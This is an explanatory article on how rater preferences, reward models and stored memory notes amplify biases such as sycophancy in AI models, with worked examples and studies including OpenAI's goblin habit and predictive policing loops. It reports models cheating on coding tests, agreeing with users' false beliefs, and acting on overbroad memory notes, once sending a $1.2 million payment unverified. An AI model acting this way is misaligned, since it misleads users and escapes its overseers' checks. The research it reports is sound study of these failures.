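Suppose the bank's customers slightly prefer agreeable answers, choosing them in 55 of every 100 comparisons. Collecting millions of ratings would not remove this preference because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, averaging cancels only errors with no consistent direction. A sample of 100 comparisons is too small to distinguish 55% from an even split, but 10,000 comparisons show the preference clearly, and a reward model learns it more exactly from them. Their hypothesis that stress shifts what paid raters reward is still untested, but the point about averaging doesn't depend on it.

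Training can also enlarge a small preference, and Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. They study sycophancy in the narrow sense of agreeing with a false belief the user has revealed, but their main formulas apply to any identifiable behaviour in an answer.

### From a 55% preference to a reward gap

The standard reward model is based on a formula called the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two answers' scores depends on the chance P that raters pick the first:

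gap = log( P / (1 − P) )

The right-hand side is the log-odds of winning. A 55% preference gives a gap of about 0.2, and a 99% preference gives about 4.6.

Real answers vary, so Shapira and colleagues look at every pair in which one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer across these pairs. If the average is above zero, an ideal reward model will score agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. Pairs in which both answers agree, or both correct, cannot create this gap.

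The formula averages log-odds rather than votes, so a majority for agreement is not enough to make the average positive. Suppose nine in ten of the bank's agreeing answers are vaguely soothing and beat the honest answer 60% of the time. The tenth flatly denies that there is a fee and wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds are about −0.09, because the denial's very low win rate outweighs the soothing answers' slight advantage.

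This result assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices fit the formula. Real choices often don't fit it, for instance when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds if the lean is large compared with the reward model's errors. When all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, a lean of 0.2 is sure to survive if the model's predictions for these pairs are off by less than 1.8 percentage points on average.

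Shapira and colleagues also suggest, only as a conjecture, why raters might lean towards agreement. Some may find a supportive answer kinder, even if they don't share the belief it supports. Others may share the belief and pick the answer they think is right. If the second reason matters much, the lean should be strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, which is nearly always the case when customers rate a deployed assistant.

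### From a reward gap to a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a reference model has a known best solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Training multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A larger β means a weaker penalty and stronger pressure towards high scores.

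Suppose the reference model gives an agreeable answer 30% of the time, all agreeable answers score 0.2 higher than the others, and β is 5. Training multiplies the weight of each agreeable answer by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.72. Out of 100 answers, the 30 agreeable ones now count as about 81.5 and the other 70 still count as 70. The agreeable share is therefore 81.5 out of 151.5, or about 54%.

A preference only 5 points above an even split has raised the rate of agreeable answers by 24 points. The result is close to the raters' 55% only by coincidence. With β at 15, the same preference would produce agreeable answers 90% of the time. The 55% is invented. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did measure stronger leanings towards agreement in two of their three datasets, though much of that agreement was deserved.

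In general, scores within each group vary. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with the weight exp(βr), meaning that answers showing the behaviour tend to have above-average weights. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change in its frequency is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is how often the reference model shows the behaviour, m₁ is the average weight of answers that show it, m₀ is the average weight of answers that don't, and Z is the average weight of all answers. In the example, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is about 1.52, which gives the same increase of 24 points.

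When β is small, the weights are almost a linear function of the scores, so the condition simplifies and the two groups' average scores are enough to predict which way a behaviour will move. The change is roughly β times p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward between the two groups. With β at 0.5, agreeable answers would rise from 30% to about 32%.

Under stronger pressure, the average score can be a poor guide to whether agreement will rise or fall. The bank's mixture of soothing answers and flat denials had a negative average, so very weak training would slightly reduce agreement. But at β = 5, training almost eliminates the denials and gives each soothing answer a weight of about 7.6, so agreement rises from 30% to about 75%. Customers' objections have removed the crudest falsehoods, but subtler ones have become more common. The reverse can also happen. In a counterexample from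 Shapira and colleagues, a few corrections with very high scores make agreement fall under strong pressure, although it would rise under weak pressure.

Some operators use a method called best-of-N instead of retraining the model. The model writes several answers, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the ranking of the scores matters, so a tiny gap between them can have a large effect. If the model is agreeable 30% of the time and every agreeable answer scores even slightly above every other answer, picking the highest-scoring of four gives an agreeable answer 76% of the time. In practice, answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, which reduces the effect of any one preference.

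### Why a confident model resists

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model shows the behaviour half the time, and close to zero when it almost always or almost never does. If the bank's assistant gives the agreeable answer 1% of the time, the same training raises that to 2.7%. If it never gives that answer, no weight can produce it, since any multiple of zero is zero. An organisation can therefore protect itself somewhat by starting with a model that gives the right answer and rarely changes it when a user suggests a wrong one.

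In the idealised theory, training on ratings changes how often a model does things it already does sometimes. This also fits Yang and colleagues' finding that most of the sycophancy in their models was present before preference training.

### What happens when the rounds repeat

Shapira and colleagues analyse a single round of training, but a deployed system goes through many. Their formula can be extended to multiple rounds, assuming raters' preferences stay the same. The outcome then depends on which model the operator uses as the reference in each round. If each updated model becomes the next reference, every round multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by 2.72.

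| Reference model | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 30% | 54% | 76% | 90% |
| Latest version | 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 17% |
| Original version | 30% | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Three rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one round at β = 15, although each round looks modest. Confidence only delays the change, and the model that started at 1% would still pass 50% in the fifth round. If every round instead uses the original version as a fixed reference, the best solution is the same each time, so the behaviour increases once and then stops. But a fixed reference also limits how much the model can improve.

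*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports the closest experiment to this. The researchers put a small language model through four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising against it. A larger reward model stood in for the human raters. Restarting each round from the original model was the most reliable method. When each round started from the latest model, the model moved further from the original with each round. With one way of combining the preference data, a model that had learnt to exploit its reward model's errors by the second round did not recover in the later rounds.

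The same experiment also supports the optimists. When the researchers restarted from the original model and kept all the preference data from earlier rounds, each new reward model matched the simulated raters more closely and was harder to exploit. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. However, Wolf and colleagues treated the simulated raters' preferences as correct by definition. If real raters lean towards agreement, a reward model that matches them more closely will copy more of that lean. The penalty in these runs was extremely weak, equivalent to a β of 10,000 in the notation used here, so an operator with a stronger penalty might see less damage from starting each round with the latest model.

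### When feedback reduces a bias

The same calculation applies when raters prefer the correction. If they prefer it 55% of the time, the gap is −0.2, and the agreeable share falls from 30% to 14% in one round. With a moving reference, it falls to 5.5% and then 2.1% in the next two rounds. The theory predicts that under weak pressure, feedback will reduce a bias whenever the unbiased answers earn higher scores on average, but under strong pressure their average weight must be higher. The model must also produce both kinds of answer often enough for raters to compare them.

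That last requirement makes old biases hard to remove. Suppose the bank's assistant fails to mention the charge for cash withdrawals abroad 99% of the time, and customers prefer the complete answer in 55% of comparisons. One round of training lowers the omission rate only to 97%, and three rounds with a moving reference lower it to 83%. The factor that protects a good model from bad feedback also limits how much good feedback can correct a biased one. If customers have no preference for the complete answer, the gap is zero and the omission rate stays at 99%.

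### How often reward models favoured agreement

To find out how common these gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user either stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure", or challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree with the user and 64 with instructions to correct the user, then scored the answers with three public reward models.

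On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest model was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

The researchers then used best-of-N selection to test whether behaviour changed as predicted. As they selected from more candidates, the share of sycophantic answers rose on questions where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. They also found that a public model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before it.

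The best-of-N test is good evidence that the gap predicts the direction of change, because the researchers measured the gap on answers from a different model. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain. The instructions to agree may also have made answers warmer or more confident. The researchers did not control for length or tone, so some reward models may have been scoring style. The figure also means that the reward models scored correction higher on most questions, which would have pushed a model towards the truth. This may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training increased sycophancy in some comparisons and not in others.

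### A penalty that cancels the gap

If the scores favour agreement, an operator can subtract a fixed amount from every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest amount that stops training from increasing such agreement:

λ = max{ 0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀) }

In the worked example, the penalty is one-fifth of log(2.72), or 0.2, which exactly cancels the gap and keeps agreeable answers at 30%. When the scores already favour correction, the penalty is zero. The researchers prove that, of all models no more sycophantic than the reference, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty therefore preserves as much as possible of what else the ratings taught. It stops the bias from growing but does not reduce the 30% that was already there.

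To use this penalty, the operator must be able to measure during training whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user's belief is false. Without the second measurement, the penalty would also apply when the assistant confirms a fee that the customer has right. The bank could check beliefs about fees against its fee table, but it would have much more trouble checking a customer's belief that an overdraft was the bank's fault. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a neutral answer can be hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement. A model trained against a faulty detector may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

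The formula requires a separate penalty for every question, based on many scored answers of both kinds. Shapira and colleagues therefore also propose a single penalty for all questions that contain a false belief. This prevents agreement from rising on average but may let it rise on some questions. They did not test either version. They cite Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, who had reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward in best-of-N selection.

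### Biases that persist in reward models

Reward models wrongly favour several things besides agreement. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, including the one at the top of a leading ranking. They used only questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24 to 63% of cases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer also reduced how often the models chose it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. All five models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list, and the writing styles of particular language models.

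The results on length show that a correction can go too far. An older reward model picked the right answer to school maths problems only 49.5% of the time when that answer was concise, but 83.7% of the time when it was padded. Developers of newer reward models had tried to remove this preference for long answers. One of those models picked the right answer 81.2% of the time when it was concise but only 56.2% when it was long, so it too often preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones.

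Fein and colleagues tried a simple fix. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before scoring it. The researchers averaged the lists for hesitant answers and for direct ones, for example, and treated the difference as the direction that represents hesitation. They then removed that direction from each list before the model scored the answer. This greatly reduced the bias against hesitant answers and reduced most of the length biases, with little loss of accuracy on a general test.

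The same repair failed for agreement. In many tests it made the reward models less likely to accept a user's wrong answer, but also less likely to benefit from a right one. One model got worse in both respects on maths questions. The share of wrong suggestions it accepted rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and the share of its own mistakes that a correct suggestion fixed fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The researchers conclude that the way these models represent agreement overlaps with useful information, which makes sense because users are often right.

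### When removing one bias feeds another

A fix that works on the reward model can still cause problems once training starts. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty on long answers. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the share of open-ended factual questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. Scores on multiple-choice questions did not change, so an operator who relied on them would have missed the drop in accuracy.

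A likely reason is that expressing doubt makes answers longer, so a penalty on length discourages it. Reward models also already prefer answers that don't express doubt. Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment, but it could in others. In a separate analysis of advice to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A bank that rewarded brevity could therefore also end up rewarding endorsement.

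They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful repair from one that has shifted the pressure to another bias. The trained model writes different answers from those in the test, and the reward model may score those answers with other biases. An operator therefore has to train a model with the repaired reward, or at least select answers with it, and then measure accuracy and any other biases that might have grown. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published repairs they reviewed came with enough evidence to show that the repair had removed the bias rather than replaced it with another.

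*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that corrects several biases at once. The method starts with a list of features that a reward model might wrongly favour, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it estimates which of these most affect the scores and adjusts the reward model to rely on them less. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The researchers also used one repaired reward model to select answers and to train language models. Another language model rated the results as less wordy, less sycophantic and of similar quality.

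This is more encouraging, partly because the researchers examined what the trained models wrote. But BiasReducer limits each adjustment so that the reward model still predicts people's recorded preferences about as well as before. That limit makes sense when the reward model has picked up a bias that its raters don't share. If the raters themselves prefer agreeable answers, removing that preference from the reward model makes it worse at predicting their choices, so the limit may leave much of the preference in place.

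## Whether a correction stays where it was given

The calculations so far assume that training makes a behaviour more or less common everywhere. Operators often want a narrower change. If one customer of the invented bank asks for shorter answers, the bank may want to shorten only that customer's answers. OpenAI intended a similarly limited change when it trained ChatGPT to be playful for users who had asked for it, but the training produced a habit that appeared for all users.

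### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit back to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. An occasional creature in a metaphor seemed harmless, and the figures caused little alarm.

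The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. This time staff found that the creatures clustered in answers to people who had selected "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt told the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words, such as "goblin", that the model had given to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. One reward was meant only to encourage the Nerdy style, but it tended to score the answers with creature words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

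OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was running with the Nerdy prompt. But as mentions of the creatures rose in those answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. OpenAI then reused some of the model's outputs as example answers for later models to imitate, which created a feedback loop. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

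In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, the instruction banned mentions of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

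### What carries over to users' ratings

The reward behind the goblins came from OpenAI, and the company does not attribute the habit to user ratings. Users' complaints helped expose it by prompting the first investigation. The episode is not evidence about whether users' ratings are biased, but it does show that a model can carry a habit from conversations where training rewarded it into other conversations. There is no obvious reason this should depend on who supplied the score. If the bank trained its assistant on ratings from student customers who enjoyed jokes, people asking about mortgage arrears might start getting jokes too.

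User ratings also depend on the kind of conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots in live use, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings varied widely between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings by recognising the activity without judging the quality of the answer. Users also tended to leave early clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so the reward model preferred wordy answers over clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, the team stopped training directly on these signals and used them only as an extra score when ranking candidate answers.

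Research published in 2025 found that one ordinary user's ratings can change a model's behaviour for everyone.

Even correct feedback on one task can make a model worse at others. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, small models lost some of their abilities, apparently because their nightly training covered some skills much more than others. If most of the bank's useful corrections concern card fees, its assistant could get better at answering questions about fees but worse at explaining loans.

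### When a trained habit stays put

Some habits do stay in the context where they were learnt. To find out why, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, recreated the goblin habit in two small open models. They also trained copies of the models to praise users' solutions, reason briefly or cheat on coding tests. They taught each copy one habit under one of 15 system prompts, then tested it under the others.

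Habits learnt under a generic prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learnt under more distinctive prompts tended to stay confined to those prompts. The researchers propose that a model has a default persona that influences its answers in every context, so training under a prompt that evokes something close to this persona changes the model's behaviour everywhere. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from the default. The further it moved, the narrower the resulting habit, with a correlation of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. This is discouraging for the bank, which would probably train its assistant under a single general prompt.

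Sycophancy learnt under a specific system prompt also spread further to other prompts when the model had first learnt to mention goblins with no system prompt. The gap between its sycophancy under that specific prompt and under others shrank from 20.7 percentage points to 7.4. This might help explain the Nerdy case, where the prompt looks distinctive enough that one would expect the habit to stay more contained.

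Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to confine a habit to the prompt it was trained under. While training the model under one prompt, they penalised any change in how it answered under the default prompt. Without the penalty, a Llama model trained under the "helpful assistant" prompt mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under other prompts. With the penalty, the figures were 64.0% and 6.1%.

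In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning on coding problems, the same penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its improvement in accuracy. An ordinary penalty for moving away from the original model also stopped the cheating, but prevented most of the improvement.

An organisation could use this method when it knows in advance which conversations a change should apply to and can mark them with a fixed prompt. Many of the bank's contexts are less clear-cut, such as a worried tone or a complaint made three messages earlier. Zhao and colleagues did not test contexts like these.

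### Turning one correction into a rule

Storing a correction as text seems to avoid the problem, because a written rule can state where it applies. The assistant still has to follow it. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often coding agents do this. They took about two months of one user's sessions and found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user. From these they built 19 new tasks with 29 checks, and ran them on six models:

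| What the agent received | Checks it satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| All the user's rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with stated scope and checks | 70.1% |

Agents sometimes repeated a rule in their plan and then broke it. The exact percentages reflect one person's preferences, so they may not hold for other users.

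TellOnce is the researchers' system for producing the kind of rule in the last row. It works in five steps:

1. A language model looks for a reusable correction in the user's message. It reads the recent conversation only to work out what the message refers to.
2. It decides whether the correction should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" creates no lasting rule, but "in this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the project. If the scope is unclear, the correction does not become an active rule.
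3. It compares the correction with existing rules and revises, replaces or adds to them. It removes a requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it.
4. Where possible, it writes a check for the rule and tries it on examples that comply, break the rule or fall outside it.
5. In later tasks it selects the rules that apply, checks the agent's work against them, and can block an action or ask for a revision. The user's current instructions override stored rules.

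Zhou and colleagues tested whether corrections carry over by having simulated users correct an agent during one set of tasks and then give no corrections during another. On ClawArena, a set of long multi-step tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one preference in 39.2% of rounds with the TellOnce memory system, compared with 81.5% with the best rival system. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, still did so in 68.8% of rounds. On travel planning, the rate was between 12.6% and 14.5% for all three models tested. Task scores changed little.

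The system was also fairly good at judging scope. Given 192 test instructions, it created no lasting rule from the 48 that concerned only the current task, and it set aside all 24 that didn't make clear when they should apply. For 105 of the 120 that should have become lasting rules, it accurately recorded the behaviour, scope and trigger.

The system selected rules less accurately as the library grew. With 47 rules, 84.8% of those it selected for a task applied, and it found 93.3% of the rules that applied. With 497 rules, these figures fell to 70.2% and 80.0%. A bank whose employees each added a few rules could soon have that many.

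### A ruling that becomes a policy

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forms rules from a person's decisions about individual cases. It helps people organise seminars by proposing plans and drafting emails, which the organiser can edit or reject. In the paper's example, a professor asks to give her talk over Zoom. No existing policy covers this, so the system stops and asks the organiser, who types "Zoom is allowed." The system then replies to the professor and adds a rule allowing Zoom when speakers request it. If another speaker asks, the system can agree without consulting the organiser.

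That saves time if the organiser meant everyone, but his three words don't show whether he did. He might have agreed only because this speaker was hard to get, and would have wanted a student from the same building to come in person.

The system also learns from edits. It writes a short summary of each one, for example that the user removed two people from a plan to contact speakers, and uses these summaries when it plans later steps. It is instructed not to guess the user's motives. This prevents it from inventing a reason, but it may then have no record of whether the two people are away this week or should never be invited.

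Long and colleagues rely on people to catch such mistakes. The organiser can read, change or delete any policy, and the screen highlights the policy behind each proposed plan. Ten people tried the system in simulations on two consecutive days. From the first session to the second, their rating of how well it reflected their values rose from 5.50 to 6.12 out of 7, and their reported effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88. Two organisers then used it for three real events, approving every action themselves. In separate tests, the system correctly judged whether existing policies covered a message in 93% of cases, but it was less reliable at choosing which policies to apply. These results show that people found the policies useful, but the researchers did not measure how often a policy learned from one case went wrong in another.

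### One employee's correction at the bank

Suppose the bank waives its 3% card fee for premium customers until 30 September. In July the assistant drafts a reply telling a premium customer that she will pay 3%, and an employee deletes the sentence. The edit is correct. Out of every 1,000 customers who ask about this fee, 50 have premium accounts, and the assistant's errors now depend on what it learns from the deletion:

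| Stored rule | Wrong answers per 1,000 in July | Wrong answers per 1,000 in October |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50 | 0 |
| Leave out the fee for premium customers until 30 September | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out the fee for premium customers | 0 | 50 |
| Leave out the fee | 950 | 1,000 |

The third rule works perfectly for two months, then stays in force after the reason for it has gone. The last rule is too broad from the start, so it turns a justified correction into a new bias.

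A rule can also have the scope its author intended and still contradict policy. An employee who is tired of arguments might tell the assistant, "From now on, when customers are upset, say that most people pay very little." The rule is clear, lasting and limited to certain conversations. TellOnce would probably accept it, because TellOnce compares a new rule with the user's words and the existing rules, not with an employer's policy. Its checks would then make the assistant break the bank's policy more reliably. Following users' corrections more often helps the organisation only if those corrections serve its objective.

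The bank could let employees' rules apply only to their own drafts until someone responsible for the fee policy approves them for wider use. This would guard against agents applying a memory that is valid for one user to other people or to a shared decision, a mistake that *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) identifies in its test of how stored memories distort answers.

### Notes that are broader than the instruction

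Models often write overly broad rules in their own notes. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the model wrote a note for future sessions. The researchers compared each note with the instruction on a five-level scale, from permission for one action to general permission for irreversible actions that affect others. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the instruction, and the average gap was about two levels.

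Liang and colleagues then gave the models simulated high-stakes tasks in which they should have asked the user or run a check before acting. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so 66 to 81% of the time and Opus 35 to 58%, depending on the kind of task. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

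Giving the two models the original transcript instead of a note helped, but they still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases. They inferred a general permission from a transcript that contained only a specific one.

Requests about tone spread in a similar way. After users had asked for kindness following a painful event, Sonnet 4.6's notes led it to prefer the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. User profiles similarly made models more agreeable in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests. After other users had complained about feedback that let errors through, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

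The researchers chose later tasks to which the memories did not apply, so these figures don't show how often such errors happen in ordinary work. The effect also varies by model. On a coding benchmark, notes from legitimate repairs of outdated tests raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74% but hardly affected Claude Fable 5's.

Rewriting notes can make them worse. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from simulated science tasks, in which an agent's notes came to recommend heat sources for any task that changed a substance's state, even though freezing water requires cooling it.

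### Finding and removing what a system has learnt

A stored rule is easier to find than a habit in the weights. The bank could search its rules for the word "fee" and read the results in an afternoon. OpenAI first measured the goblin habit in November and found the cause only after launching GPT-5.4. The habit involved an unusual word that staff could count, and it was concentrated among users who had chosen a particular setting. The bank might have neither clue if its assistant gradually became vaguer about fees.

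Reading the rules is not enough, though, because Liang and colleagues found that a note's apparent breadth did not consistently predict how much unsafe behaviour it caused. The bank would have to compare the assistant's answers with and without a rule, including its answers to older test questions. This is quick for stored text, but for something learnt in training it may require training another model.

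Many memory systems mark a withdrawn rule as invalid instead of deleting it, so that auditors can see which rules applied when. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a withdrawn policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. None of the five systems enforced the withdrawal in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the withdrawn one higher in every scenario, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Shen and colleagues propose a guard that checks whether each record is still valid before the agent sees it.

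*STALE* (2026), a test built on 400 conflicts between old and new information, found that models could recognise that a memory was outdated and still fail to apply the update. They were also easily misled by questions that assumed the old information was still true. An employee who asks the assistant in October to "explain the premium waiver" might therefore get a confident description of an offer that has ended. Editing a memory can also introduce errors. In *StaleBench* (2026), one method that corrected an outdated entry also altered a neighbouring fact when it ran on a smaller model.

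Engineers can repair these software faults, but when a habit is in the model's weights, operators often add an instruction to suppress it, as OpenAI did in Codex. Zhao and colleagues tested how well this works in an extreme case by training a small model to accept harmful requests, then giving it a system prompt telling it to refuse them. Acceptance fell from 100% to 26.2%, whereas the original model had accepted none. OpenAI's instruction also left the habit in place, and the company published a command for removing the instruction so that users could restore the references to goblins.

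A stored rule can affect the model's weights if the operator trains on answers written under it. Suppose the bank's assistant follows the rule "leave out the fee" for a month, customers rate the shorter answers highly, and the bank adds the best-rated ones to its training data. Deleting the rule will not remove what the next version learns from those answers. To prevent this, the bank would have to record which rules the assistant followed in each answer, and discard the affected answers whenever it withdrew a rule.

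## Whether changed systems change their users and their future data

The bank trains its assistant on ratings from customers who have read the assistant's answers, yet it treats those ratings as independent evidence about the answers. If vague answers about fees change what customers know, expect or report, the bank has less evidence that anything is wrong. New feedback can still expose the fault if customers' reactions stay the same.

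A system can influence its future data by affecting which facts people record, how they judge what they see, and who keeps using it.

### Police patrols that confirmed old records

The best-known example of a system affecting its own future data is PredPol, software that police in Los Angeles and other American cities used in the 2010s to predict where crime would happen. Officers patrolled the places it flagged, and the crimes they recorded there were used in its next predictions.

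In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what PredPol's algorithm would have done with police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. The American Mathematical Society reports that the algorithm would have targeted Black people about twice as often as white people, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. When Lum and Isaac assumed that extra patrols led to extra arrests, the algorithm predicted more and more crime in the same places.

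This can happen even if officers record everything they see correctly. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and officers find a crime on 10% of their visits to either. Because of old records, the software sends 900 of 1,000 patrols to district A and 100 to district B. The officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, so the new records also suggest that A has nine times as much crime, and the software again sends 900 patrols there. As HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) point out, even representative crime data would become unrepresentative once the algorithm began to direct patrols. (HRDAG is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.)

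Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the loop as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. A ball is drawn at random and an officer goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. When two districts have the same crime rate, the mix of colours settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start, so the system never learns that the rates are equal. When the rates differ, the district with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols. For example, if officers find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets 100% of patrols, whereas a proportionate system would send it 52%.

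How soon this happens depends on how long the software keeps old records. If each round of predictions uses only the previous round's records, the odds in favour of B grow by a tenth each round, and B goes from half the patrols to about 90% in 23 rounds. If the software keeps every record, the same shift requires billions of times as many records as it started with, so with such a small difference the loop would hardly matter in practice. The Oakland districts that Ensign and colleagues simulated differed more in crime, and old records gradually expired in the simulation. All patrols eventually went to the district with more crime, although its share would have been 57% in one comparison and 61% in the other if patrols had been proportionate to crime. The researchers report similar results when records don't expire.

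Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more records from the places that police visit most. In the example with equal crime, the software would ignore nine in ten of the crimes found in A and one in ten of those found in B, leaving nine from each. In simulations, both the urn and PredPol's algorithm then moved towards the true crime rates. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it. The remedy assumes that officers and residents report crime equally well everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is often untrue.

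The bank's loan records have a similar gap, since rejected applicants have nothing to repay. If the bank has stopped lending to some group altogether, there are no repayment records for that group to reweight. To find out whether the system is wrong about the applicants it rejects, the bank would have to lend to a few of them at random and accept some losses.

### What happened when police used the software

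PredPol's maker objected that its product did not predict drug crimes. Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes the company's explanation that officers can enforce drug laws selectively.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a police analyst, with the source assigned at random. Each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

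Police made about twice as many arrests in the areas the algorithm chose as in those the analysts chose. But the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and the number of arrests per crime was about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly came from the public, so the extra arrests did not feed into its next predictions. The trial therefore supports the view that governance matters, since the choice of data prevented one possible feedback loop.

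The trial is weaker evidence that the software was fair. Brantingham and Mohler had co-written the paper describing PredPol's method. The trial compared the algorithm with analysts, whose choices may have been biased too, and the researchers say that it cannot show whether the arrests themselves were biased. Because days using the algorithm's map alternated with days using the analysts' map in the same divisions, the trial also could not have detected a bias that built up over months in the crime records behind both maps.

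### When a loop stays stable

Feedback loops don't always make a bias grow without limit. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) worked out how far a bias can grow when a model's outputs become part of its own training data. In each round of their setup, people label m new examples, the current model labels k more, and the developer retrains the model on everything collected so far.

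Their condition for stability is "uniform faithfulness". A training method is uniformly faithful if the bias in the model's outputs always stays within a small margin, δ, of the bias in the data it learnt from. If this holds, and the margin does not widen as the dataset grows, the model's bias can never differ from that of the original human data by more than

((m + k) / m) · δ

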